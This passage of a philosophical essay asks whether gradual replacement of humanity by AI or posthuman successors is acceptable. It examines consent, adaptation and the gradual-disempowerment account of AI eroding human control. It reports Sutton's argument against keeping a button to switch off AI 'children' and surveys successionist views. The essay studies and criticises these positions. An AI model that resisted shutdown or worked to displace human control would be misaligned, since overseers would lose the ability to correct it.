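# Whether gradual change makes the replacement of humanity ethically acceptable

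## Human succession and the argument from small steps

Human succession is the replacement of humanity by beings that are not human, whether altered descendants, uploaded minds (software copies of human minds) or AI systems. Roboticists, philosophers and technology entrepreneurs have argued since the 1980s about whether it would be a disaster or an achievement. Some people take a position in between. They would reject a sudden replacement but accept the same outcome if it came in small steps and the people alive at each step agreed to it, got used to it and cared for whoever came next. Their reasoning, called the argument from small steps, is that succession is acceptable if each step toward it is acceptable.

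Two futures could end in the same world, one with cities, music and research but no human beings. In the first, the change takes a year. In January eight billion people share the planet with a new population of artificial minds, and by December only the artificial minds remain. In the second, the change takes forty generations, roughly a thousand years, and no one lives through a year that feels like the end of anything. Early on, parents choose gene edits against disease. Their grandchildren choose implants, later families raise children with more artificial tissue than their parents had, and by the fortieth generation nobody is left whom we would call human.

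The second future seems less bad partly because it need not involve mass killing or mass conversion at frightening speed. The first must involve one or the other, since eight billion people cannot all die of old age within a year. That is an enormous difference, but it concerns the individuals who lose their lives. Both futures end with no humans, so they are equal in that respect. Anyone who thinks the disappearance of humanity is bad in itself, in addition to the deaths, has to explain how the extra 999 years make it better.

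Succession can be a transformation, in which we become something else, or a replacement, in which something else takes our place. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, uses this distinction to sort the people in Silicon Valley who welcome a world after humans. Some want posthumans who are extensions of themselves, created through enhancement or uploading, and others want to build autonomous AIs from scratch that displace us. Torres opposes both. Over forty generations, the distinction becomes hard to draw. A child with edited genes is plainly a descendant, but a machine that a family brings up is one only in a loose sense, and the generations may include every kind of case in between.

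### Four things "gradual" can mean

A change can be gradual because each stage differs only slightly from the last (small steps), because it takes a long time (slow pace), because the old and the new coexist for a while (overlap), or because people can still stop or reverse it. The change in the forty-generation story seems gradual in all four ways, which is much of the story's appeal, but a change can easily be gradual in some of these ways and not others.

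The classic case of small steps at high speed is a single operation that the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagines in *After Life*. The patient is fully conscious. A robot surgeon scans the first few millimetres of the brain's surface, writes a program that models that layer, and runs it on a computer beside the bed. While the patient presses a button, the program's output overrides the signals of the real tissue; when the patient releases it, the tissue takes over again. Once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes up in a new one.

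The button gives the patient less chance to go back than it seems to. The patient can reject each layer until approving it, but not afterwards, so someone who has second thoughts at layer 200 has already lost the first 199. A process can therefore be reversible at every step, in the sense that the person can reject that step before approving it, and still offer no way to undo the earlier steps.

Slow change can come in big jumps. Suppose nothing happens for five centuries, and then every child born after a certain date has an artificial brain. Five centuries later, no child has a body. The whole change takes a thousand years, about as long as the forty generations, but it happens in two large, abrupt steps.

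Overlap does not require small steps either. Derek Shiller suggests in his *Bioethics* paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity might gradually die out, each generation significantly smaller than the last, with artificial progeny to keep the last humans company. Old and new would share the planet for a long time, yet the newcomers could be as unlike us at the start as at the end. Many insects have small steps without overlap. The adults die in autumn and the eggs hatch in spring, so the generations never meet, though each differs very little from its parents.

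A sudden change may be easier to undo than a slow one. If a whole population uploaded itself in one night and left its bodies in safe storage, anyone could return the next morning. But if a population changed gently over forty generations and lost the ability to have children without machines by the fifth, later generations could not go back, even if every later step were tiny, slow and full of affection.

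### The argument in numbered form

1. The people living at each step consent to it.
2. Those whom the step affects adapt to it.
3. Care links each stage to the next.
4. If every step in a series is acceptable, the result of the series is acceptable.
5. So the outcome, a world without humans, is acceptable.

A series is the whole sequence of steps, judged as one change from first state to last. The fourth premise is the transmission principle.

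The first three premises are supposed to establish that each step is acceptable. To do so they need another premise, which defenders tend to leave unstated, that consent, adaptation and care are enough to make a step acceptable. This could be denied, since people consent and adapt to awful things, but suppose it is true. Call the stages s₀ to s₄₀, where s₀ is the world today. The first three premises then yield forty judgements, that it is acceptable to go from s₀ to s₁, from s₁ to s₂, and so on. The conclusion is that it is acceptable to go from s₀ to s₄₀, which none of those judgements covers. Only the transmission principle connects the judgements to the conclusion. In effect it treats acceptability as transitive, like "taller than" and unlike "lives next door to".

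Each premise also relies on a different sense of "gradual". Consent means more while people can still stop the process. Adaptation takes time, so it depends mostly on pace. Care depends on overlap, because nobody can look after a successor they never meet. Small steps make the transmission principle tempting, since it is hard to believe that forty barely noticeable changes could add up to something terrible. A succession that is gradual in one of these ways may therefore satisfy one premise but not another.

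The argument is still appealing, mostly because ordinary history has also changed people gradually. A villager from a thousand years ago would find much of modern life baffling and some of it wicked, yet few of us think the changes in between were wrong. A defender will ask why the next long series of changes would be wrong if that one was acceptable. The economist Robin Hanson uses this comparison with ordinary descendants to defend artificial ones.

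### Shiller's argument from better lives

The argument from small steps defends the process by which people reach the final world, and its premises don't describe that world. Shiller argues instead from what the final world would be like.

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can't be fulfilled. The moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make the lives of later generations much better if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if different beings would come to exist as a result.

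Shiller defends that principle by appealing to a more familiar one. Most people agree that it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own gain, even though the people who suffer for it would exist only because of our choice. But if our choices determine who will exist, no particular future person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Our objection must therefore be to choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one. And if it is wrong to choose the lower level, Shiller argues, we should expect to have just as much reason to choose the higher.

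Shiller adds the premise that land, energy and materials are finite. He concludes that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who need fewer resources, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them. Nobody may force this on people who do not want it, it involves no suicide, and people may keep a right to have natural children. Shiller leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or merely the decent thing to do.

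Shiller's argument involves a gradual decline only because its principle applies only when existing people lose little, and a slow decline in good company is a humane way to keep their losses small. If two routes led to the same creatures with the same losses to the living, Shiller's premises would give no reason to prefer the one with more steps. They would favor the faster one, because every generation along the way is a generation of lives that could have been better. The quickest route that respects the ban on force and suicide is for everyone to stop having children, which would take about a century, so on Shiller's premises a thousand-year decline wastes about nine hundred years.

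Shiller rejects something close to the forty-generation path, the proposal that we use medicine and genetics to perfect human beings instead of replacing them. He argues that human bodies "were not created to be easy to fix", that starting from scratch will most likely be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space.

Shiller's defence fails if the successors have no inner life, and Shiller grants that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know this. The argument from small steps has no way to detect the problem. Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) is a commentary on Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça's proposal to prepare artificial successors as insurance against a catastrophe. In it, Erler asks how many of us would extend our lives by years spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we wrote brilliant books in that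 state, and thinks few would. Yet a series of agreeable steps could end with beings like that, who behave as if they consented, adapted and cared. Any defence based only on the process therefore has a serious gap, and closing it requires judging the outcome too.

Shiller's argument also has a weak point in its second assumption, that leaving out the vices will be comparatively easy. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, but Shiller offers little support for it beyond the observation that evolution selected for survival and not for happiness. Shiller concedes that a sceptic may read the whole paper as a reductio of its assumptions.

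### From "mind children" to 2026

Both ways of thinking go back to Moravec. His book *Mind Children* (1988, excerpted on organism.earth) describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In this future, culture takes over from biology as machines do more each year to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture no longer needs human biology. Moravec did not regard this as a loss, and in his next book, quoted in The Futurist (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" and that we can view them as children of our minds.

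Moravec softens the idea of replacement by treating the machines as our children. For people who would rather join these mechanical children than listen to them explain their discoveries in baby talk, he describes a brain operation that uploads the mind. The changes that follow apply the argument from small steps to a single life. The uploaded mind speeds itself up a thousandfold, gets bored, and turns down its boredom. It can then work on very long problems, so it needs a bigger short-term memory and then a bigger long-term one. It replaces its own skills with other people's better ones. In the long run, Moravec writes, you will mostly remember other people's experiences, and the concept of identity will lose its present meaning. Each change is a sensible response to the one before it, but Moravec does not ask whether the patient would have agreed to the last one before the operation.

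His phrase is still in use. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI, on being part of the last generation that would have to think about having children biologically.

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward) and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sutton compares AIs to children. In an October 2025 Wall Street Journal interview, which Slashdot excerpted under the title *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. This is nearly the reverse of Moravec's button. Sutton uses the care in the third premise to argue against having the chance to stop, though that chance gives the first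 premise much of its force. Other supporters rely on the outcome and say little about steps. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI development to aim at a "worthy successor" to humankind, as Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species whose job is to start up the next one. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement.

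*Eigenism* (2026) criticises the utilitarian calculation on which a vast number of barely contented digital minds outweighs human civilisation. It also warns that replacement may come without violence, if people stand by while economic forces erode human influence. The first point does not quite apply to Shiller, whose successors have excellent lives, but the second is a problem for anyone who thinks a peaceful process is a sufficient defence of replacement. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, worries less about extinction than about "handover", in which people survive but an AI directs their future, and finds it hard to see what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

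The most direct objection to the argument from small steps comes from Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Kulveit does not rule out that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover after reflection, but objects when defenders go from there to claiming that the kinds of succession likely to happen by default are good. Because most people want their children to inherit the future, Kulveit argues, the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery, and neither makes it right. The argument from small steps in effect replies by offering a third way, which is to ask people one step at a time and go on only when they agree. Kulveit has reason to be suspicious of this, having described with colleagues the gradual disempowerment of humanity, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises as a loss of human control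 over economy, culture and state through incremental AI disruption. A series of small agreements might be an honest alternative to trickery, or a means of carrying it out.

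## Consent to each step and consent to the whole

Whether a series of small agreements is honest depends on what people agree to each time. In the third of the forty generations, a woman wants a memory implant and agrees to have a clinic put one in. Her consent makes this ordinary surgery rather than a grave assault. The first premise of the argument from small steps assumes that consent likewise makes every step of the transition acceptable.

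### What a valid yes covers

Medical ethics has the most developed account of when consent is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when a competent person understands the relevant facts and agrees voluntarily. A fourth condition, that the person has authority over what is being decided, is rarely in doubt in hospitals because patients mostly decide about their own bodies.

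The woman can meet all four conditions. The surgeon tells her the risks, and she understands them. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, even a competent and willing person must also understand what she is authorising. Nobody threatens her. She is competent in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, because she is able to make this particular decision. The operation is on her own head.

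Defenders of gradual change are right that small steps make most of the requirements of consent easier to meet. A surgeon can explain a memory implant in an afternoon, and a patient who could never weigh up a thousand years of history can weigh up an implant. But the decision is easier only because it covers less, so her consent covers less too. We always consent to something "under a certain description", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. If the surgery is also one of forty steps toward a world without humans, a patient who agreed to it as a memory implant has not agreed to it as a step toward that world, or to the other thirty-nine steps.

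Something similar happens with personal data. Someone lets one app see their location, another their shopping and another their sleep, and each request is harmless. A company that buys all three sets of data can work out that the person is pregnant or ill. The person may have validly consented to each app's request, but they never consented to the combined profile.

### Hidden directions and unknown ones

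Suppose the company behind the implant has planned all forty steps. It designs each product to make the next one necessary, and tells the woman the truth about her own implant but nothing about the other steps. She will die centuries before the end, so one could ask whether the company has withheld anything she needed to know.

Courts have used three tests for what a doctor must disclose, and the same tests can be applied to a company that sells a woman an implant as the first step in a plan to end humanity. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose whatever their profession usually discloses. It is the weakest of the three, because the company would meet it if its competitors don't disclose such plans either. The reasonable person standard requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and most reasonable people would want to know about the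 plan. The individual standard requires them to disclose whatever this particular patient would find pertinent given her own idea of a good life, so a woman who cares about the survival of her species should be told even if her neighbors wouldn't care. Under either of the last two standards, the woman's consent is defective even for the implant if she wasn't told of the plan. A series of steps built on such consents is salami-slicing, the use of small moves to reach an outcome that people would resist if someone attempted it all at once.

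More often there will be no plan, and nobody will know where the changes are leading. Ethicists treat honest ignorance far more leniently than concealment. A volunteer in an early drug trial can give valid consent even though nobody yet knows the side effects. By the same reasoning, the woman's consent to her implant is valid. But it doesn't extend to the final outcome, since nobody could have described that outcome to her.

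Someone who accepts a risk accepts the result only if they know what they might lose and have the right to risk it. A man who bets his rent money can't complain when he loses it, because he knew he might and the money was his. A defender might argue that the woman also accepted the result by accepting the risk, but she didn't know she was risking humanity and had no right to do so.

### Would it help to know the direction?

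Suppose each generation knows that the steps lead to a world without humans in about a thousand years, and each agrees to its own step anyway. This is the most favorable case for the first premise, but I think even here consent to each step does not by itself amount to consent to the whole series.

Foreseeing an outcome is different from authorising it. A surgeon may tell a patient that most people who have a first operation go on to need a second. If the patient consents to the first, the surgeon still needs consent for the second, and the patient may refuse it even after repeatedly agreeing to it. Likewise, the third generation in a gradual replacement of humanity can know where the process is heading and take its own step for its own reasons, expecting a later generation to stop, without authorising the whole replacement.

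A generation could try to consent to the whole series of changes at once. Blanket consent is already allowed in some settings. Since 2018, American federal rules have let people who give blood in one medical trial authorise its use in any future trial. Bioethicists are warier of patients who agree in advance to whatever a doctor decides, and they think people cannot waive some rights, such as the right not to be enslaved and possibly the right to leave a clinical trial. If a generation approves the series but keeps the right to stop, it has consented only to the start. If it gives up that right for itself and all later generations, it has given the kind of consent that ethicists trust least.

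A shared plan would come closer to real series consent. Runners in a relay each run one leg, but all of them intend the team to finish. Similarly, if all forty generations wanted a world of successors and took their steps to bring it about, it would be fair to say they had chosen the series together. Someone could also sincerely want the slow version and not the fast one, because the slow one spares the living. But that person approves of the destination as well as the route, and so has to defend the destination on its merits, which the argument from small steps was meant to make unnecessary. If Kulveit is right that most people want their children to inherit the future, people who knew where the series led would probably refuse the first step.

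Even a complete description of the change would leave out what it is like to be one of the successors. The philosopher Laurie Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it changes our knowledge or our core values so deeply that we cannot grasp it beforehand. Some philosophers hold that a patient can still validly consent to such an experience if they know that their understanding is poor and prefer to go ahead anyway. That is plausible when the patient is risking their own mind, but less plausible when someone is deciding on behalf of other people.

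### Dissenters, children and the unborn

A generation consists of billions of people who disagree, so it cannot consent as a single person can. Suppose 95 percent of the tenth generation want the next step and 5 percent do not. In medicine, a competent adult's refusal of a serious intervention normally settles the matter, even when doctors recommend it and others would benefit. By the same standard, the majority may alter themselves but not those who refuse.

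This is awkward for the argument, because humanity does not end if the refusers stay as they are and have human children. A transition that relied on consent alone could therefore not be completed until nobody wanted to go on living as a human being among other human beings. That might happen eventually, but majority votes would not bring it about, however many were held. Premise 1 sounds modest only because "the people living at each step" is easily read as most people, when the argument needs everyone.

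The majority can also make refusal difficult without using force. Once schools and employers assume that everybody has an implant, a refuser's daughter will struggle to find work. People may also get used to having fewer choices, which makes their later consent harder to trust. The refusers have no general right that their neighbors stay like them. But the majority's consent to its own alteration doesn't cover what the refusers lose by it, so the majority would have to justify those losses in some other way, perhaps by compensating the refusers.

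Parents decide for young children. Acting without a patient's agreement is usually justified on the grounds that the patient would have agreed, as when surgeons operate on someone who is unconscious. A gene edit that prevents a fatal disease easily passes this test. An edit that leaves a child unable to reproduce without machines is much harder to justify, because many people would want to keep that ability, and the parents' enthusiasm for the change is irrelevant.

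We can't properly ask whether people not yet born would consent, because the answer depends on whom we imagine asking. Beings at the fortieth step would presumably approve of the changes that made them, but the humans who might have lived instead might well disapprove. Hume and Jefferson faced a related difficulty when they asked whether ancestors can bind their descendants to a government. Still, it would be unreasonable to demand the consent of the unborn, since no generation has ever had it for building roads, fighting wars or having children. A step is not wrong merely because future people did not agree to it. But then consent cannot be what makes its effects on them acceptable, and a defender of gradual replacement needs some other reason.

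### People who owe their existence to the change

The defender may reply that later people need no justification because they have nothing to complain about. Somebody in the thirtieth generation might be angry at having a half-artificial body and no natural children, and blame the third generation for accepting implants. But had the third generation refused them, different people would have met, or the same people would have conceived at different moments. Different eggs and sperm would have produced different children, so the angry descendant would never have existed. If that descendant's life is worth living, the third generation has not made that person worse off.

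Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces its main versions to Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. The problem arises when we combine the fact that earlier choices affect who is born with the attractive idea that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Parfit's central case works like Shiller's example of heating the planet. A community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries but much worse for later people, who would not have existed without that choice. Parfit thought the great fall in the quality of life must still give us some reason against the choice.

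In Kavka's more shocking case, a couple signs a contract with a rich man, who pays them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. Without the contract, they would have had a different child or none. The child's life is hard but worth living, so the child can't claim that the contract made it worse off. Nearly everyone agrees with Kavka that the couple acted outrageously.

An act may wrong a person without making them worse off. James Woodward explains this by appeal to rights. In his example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right. David Velleman adds that a child does not waive the right to be born into good enough circumstances by being glad to have been born. Parfit doubted this. He suggested that if people do not regret the act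 that created them, we may treat them as having waived the right, much as we assume that an unconscious patient would agree to heart surgery. Another hard case for Woodward's side is an enslaved couple with no means of escape. Any children they have will be enslaved, so a strict rights view seems to condemn them for having any.

I find the rights reply convincing for Kavka's child, but it helps opponents of succession less than it seems to. It applies when the later lives are bad in a way nobody should have to accept. Successors who flourish, as Shiller's would, have no violated rights. Humans who never come to exist have none either, since never existing doesn't make a person worse off. Anyone who thinks the loss of humanity matters beyond its effect on particular people has to judge the final world directly.

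The non-identity problem doesn't excuse every harm, though. If a man buries broken glass in the woods and then conceives a child, that child may owe its existence to his having spent the afternoon digging. A neighbor's child who was already born does not, and can complain if the glass cuts their foot. Everyone alive when a step in a slow transition happens is in the same position as the neighbor's child. A member of the tenth generation may therefore have no complaint about the first eight steps but an ordinary complaint about the ninth, which was taken during their childhood.

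### Sensible handovers that nobody adds up

The people in the story so far have chosen freely, but in many real transitions they would choose under pressure, and it is hard to say when pressure invalidates consent. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. A poor man who joins a risky drug trial because he can't afford the medicine otherwise has no decent alternative, but nobody has threatened him. If lacking decent alternatives were enough to invalidate consent, a rich woman could not validly accept an unpleasant drug that saves her life, which is absurd. One proposed solution is that an offer undermines consent only when it unfairly removes options, as a robber's does.

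Competition fits the usual definition of coercion poorly. A firm that must automate or go bankrupt is not being threatened by anyone, as a robbery victim is. Its rivals have removed its option of staying in business without automating, but each of them faced the same choice. Under that definition no firm coerces another, even though the result may be one that none of them wants.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without us. If machines can do what we do for less, these systems will depend on us less, and our ability to steer them will weaken too.

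Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP, and wages and other payments for work have stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. People have money to spend largely because their work is worth paying for. But a manager may face a competitor that has handed purchasing and investment decisions to an AI system that works around the clock and can be copied for the cost of the computers it runs on. Human staff need years of training and come with minimum wages and payroll taxes, so a manager who keeps them in charge may lose the company. Meanwhile, workers stop training for jobs that may disappear, which makes further automation even more attractive. The economy can boom throughout, and people may even grow richer while they lose their say over what it produces.

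Decisions about culture are more intimate. A lonely person may turn to an AI companion because it is patient at three in the morning, and a songwriter may use AI software because it is cheap and quick. Once enough conversation and entertainment runs through AI systems, anyone who abstains misses out on a good part of social life. Kulveit and colleagues think this removes a natural limit on harmful ideas. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with them. If machines can also invent and spread ideas, a belief could flourish even if it ruins the people who hold it.

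Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse an order. A ministry that automates its work provides faster service with less petty corruption and keeps pace with rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely result to states that live on oil revenue, where citizens have less leverage because the state depends less on them.

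The authors think that change in one of these systems is more likely to spread to the others than to be held in check by them. Firms that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Remedies can also backfire. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for money, whereas before the state depended on them. It therefore becomes more important that the state keeps serving its citizens, but less likely that it will.

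The managers, the lonely and the ministers each solve their own immediate problem, and no one needs to plot. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that this kind of competition ends with us "choosing something that no one endorses". He expects politicians to promise human oversight and fail to deliver it, because any country that kept the promise would fall behind. He also says that no one ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

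This seriously weakens premise 1. Many of the people affected by each step do not consent even to that step. For example, a manager chooses automation, and the staff and customers live with it. Those who do consent agree to an efficient purchasing system or a pleasant companion, and nobody is asked about the whole series of changes.

The paper can't establish how likely all this is, because it argues from incentives and historical comparisons. Its weakest point is probably ownership. If humans own the machines, the profits should go to humans, who would be richer than ever. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet missed out on most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. But he concedes that he has no conclusive account of why people could not go on collecting a small share forever. Disempowerment is also not the same as succession,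 since humans might survive as comfortable dependents, though the paper says extinction could plausibly follow.

### Would people really put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who write about slow catastrophe, describe the process as far too smooth. In Jedlička's view, they treat technology as nearly the only active force and people as onlookers, and their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies also push back.

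Jedlička describes several mechanisms that the scenarios leave out or barely develop. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing. They also organise in response, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained for rules on AI in 2023. Early decisions about a technology can be hard for later generations to reverse, as when the British Parliament settled the width of railway tracks in 1846. China, the European Union and the United States regulate AI so differently that a uniform global slide seems unlikely. And while some people become attached to AI companions, others resist because they feel their freedom shrinking. Jedlička calls the possible outcome a "social singularity",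 a rupture in society that people's expectation of superhuman AI causes before the technology arrives, and which might even prevent it from arriving.

The criticism seriously weakens any claim that the slide would be steady, worldwide or inevitable, but it does much less to weaken the objection that nobody chose the whole series of steps. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest breaks out. The machine-breakers only partly support the criticism, because the machines stayed. Path dependence supports Kulveit and colleagues, since it means that early users choose for later ones without asking them. And if open conflict decides the matter, one side's victory does not mean that everyone agreed to the outcome.

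Resistance could nevertheless improve the chances of genuine consent. People who fight over where a series of steps is leading have noticed that the steps are connected, and they may force a vote on them together. Jedlička's turbulent futures contain moments when a society could accept or reject the whole change. The smooth future has no such moments, and its calm would be poor evidence of agreement if automated policing makes protest ineffective, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

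### Languages, markets and customs

Defenders have a good reply to these objections, which is that hardly any large change has ever come about by collective consent. Latin speakers changed their pronunciation and dropped word endings for their own convenience, and after some centuries their language had become French and Latin was no longer anyone's mother tongue. Nobody voted on this change, and nobody was wronged by the lack of a vote. Markets also reshape whole cities without collective consent, and governments change traffic rules without every citizen's agreement, even though the changes greatly affect who dies on the roads.

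Robert Nozick gives the best-known version of this idea in political philosophy. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he holds that any distribution of property is just if people first acquired the property justly and then passed it on through just transfers. On this view, if basketball fans willingly pay to watch Wilt Chamberlain until he is far richer than they are, nobody needs to approve the resulting pattern of wealth. G. A. Cohen objected that a person can be forced to do something and still do it freely, so people may have been forced into some choices even if they made every choice freely. The manager who automates to avoid bankruptcy seems to be an example.

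The reply does establish that a series of changes can be unobjectionable even though nobody chose it, so the lack of a collective choice is not a sufficient objection to succession. But dreadful customs can also spread without anyone's decision. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, largely because other families did and an unbound girl was hard to marry off. The lack of a collective decision doesn't settle whether the practice was wrong. We judge it by what it did to the girls, and the death of Latin doesn't trouble us because its speakers' descendants were fine.

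Kulveit and colleagues would add that past changes, even unplanned ones, always left societies dependent on people. Regimes and ideologies that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they could not function without people. A handover to machines would remove that safeguard, so the fact that most earlier gradual changes were harmless is weak evidence that this one would be.

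The need for explicit consent also depends on what is at stake. In medicine, the case for it grows as an intervention becomes riskier, more far-reaching and more controversial. A nurse can take blood from a patient who holds out an arm, but a surgeon needs explicit consent to remove a kidney. By this standard, there is a weak case for requiring explicit consent to a gradual change in how people pronounce a vowel, and about the strongest possible case for requiring it before the end of humanity. Similarly, citizens of democracies let their representatives decide almost everything for them, but not whether to give up the vote for good.

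## How people adapt to each change

The second premise of the argument from small steps is that the people affected by each step adapt to it. Someone might therefore think the lack of consent to the whole series matters little. People probably do adapt, but "adapt" can mean that they learn to live well in new conditions, lower their standards, or forget what they have lost. Only learning to live well counts in favor of the change.

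In one version of the forty-generation story, people lose the ability to have children without machines by the fifth generation. In the tenth, an interviewer asks people whether they are content with how they have children, and nine in ten say yes. Three kinds of adaptation could each produce this result. People may have learned to live well with the change, because the clinics are excellent and childbirth no longer injures anyone. They may have lowered their standards, so that people who would once have wanted three children no longer want more than the one the clinics allow each couple. Or they may have forgotten, since nobody alive has met a person who had a child without asking permission, and so needing permission doesn't seem like a restriction.

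### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* gives the standard account of lowered standards. Elster calls the process adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust their preferences to the options they have been left with. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

Elster was arguing against the utilitarian idea that a society does well when it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him. If people adjusted perfectly to whatever they had, every arrangement would satisfy them equally, and their satisfaction couldn't help us choose between them.

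If people will adapt to every step toward a world of flourishing successors, they will probably also adapt to every step toward a world of miserable ones, and to staying human. This is a serious problem for premise 2, because a premise that is true of all these futures can't favor one of them.

Elster considered only some adjustments to circumstances suspect. A Stoic or a Buddhist may knowingly train herself to want less, whereas the fox changes his mind through a process he is unaware of. Elster also separated adaptation from learning by asking whether the preference would reverse if the old option came back. A villager who moves to a city and learns to love it will still love it when she is free to go home, but the fox will probably want the grapes again if he can reach them.

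The test works well for the tenth generation. If a clinic could restore natural childbearing and most people hurried to sign up, that would show they had been content only because they lacked the option. But nobody can run the test after a step that permanently removes the old option, and those are the steps where we would most like to know the answer. The test can also miss cases, because some people adjust so thoroughly to a narrow life that they refuse the missing option when it becomes available.

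### Adaptations worth having

Most of us have preferences shaped by our options, and many of them seem healthy. A man who is too short for professional basketball takes up chess and comes to love it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The chess player can say why he loves chess, and it wouldn't trouble him to learn that he would have played basketball if he had been taller.

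By this standard, the contentment of the tenth generation could count for a great deal. Suppose a couple know that people once had children without clinics, and that their own wish for one child developed under the one-child rule. If they still think one child is right for them, it would be condescending to tell them they are deceived. But some of the forty steps alter minds. If a step changes what people care about, their later approval is partly a result of that step, so it is a weaker check than the chess player's.

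Disability is the hardest case for anyone who discounts people's contentment because they have adapted. Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and non-disabled people often reply that they have merely got used to a bad situation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability and adaptive preference* that this reply assumes its conclusion. Calling a preference adaptive in the damaging sense assumes that the person has settled for something worse, but disabled people's testimony was supposed to help answer whether disability is worse.

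Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with earlier common sense. It was probably obvious to most people in the 1950s that being gay was less good than being straight, and to Europeans in the 1200s that being female was less good than being male. If people could dismiss the testimony of anyone whose condition they thought inferior, then people in 1955 could have dismissed the testimony of every happy gay man.

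A defender of gradual succession can point to someone in the thirtieth generation, with a half-artificial body and a child made in a clinic, who seems to us to have settled for less but says their life is splendid. If we answer that this person has only adapted, the defender can reply that we have assumed a human life is better, which is the point in dispute.

I would not be fair to Barnes to treat this as a trick, and it does defeat the lazy version of the objection.

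The comparison with disability has limits, though. Many disabled people became disabled as adults, so they can compare both conditions, and nearly all of them live among people who are not disabled. They also complain about stairs, employers and benefit offices, so their contentment is not a habit of approving of everything. Late in a gradual replacement of humanity, nobody has lived both before and after the changes, and few humans remain to compare experiences with.

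Such testimony is also about the speaker's own life. A deaf woman who says her life is good gives strong evidence that it is, but she hasn't said it would be fine if music vanished from the world. Similarly, if members of the thirtieth generation say their lives go well, that doesn't settle whether the world has lost something by having no humans in it.

Showing that people have adapted well to a gradual replacement of humanity would take evidence other than their contentment. Suppose that in the tenth generation some towns still live in the old way, people can move freely in both directions, and schools teach honestly what life was like before the changes. If most people who try the old life return to the new one, and they are healthy, have close friends and still complain about particular things, they have very probably learned to live well. This evidence depends on the old way of life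 surviving somewhere. It becomes scarcer as the replacement proceeds, and nobody can collect more of it after the last step.

### Forgetting across generations

People can forget what has been lost without changing their standards. In a 1995 note, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and that generation treats the smaller stocks as normal. A shifting baseline is this tendency to measure change against recent conditions instead of the original ones.

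If a bay loses a fifth of its remaining fish in each generation, about 11 percent of the original stock is left after ten generations, though no generation has seen more than a fifth disappear.

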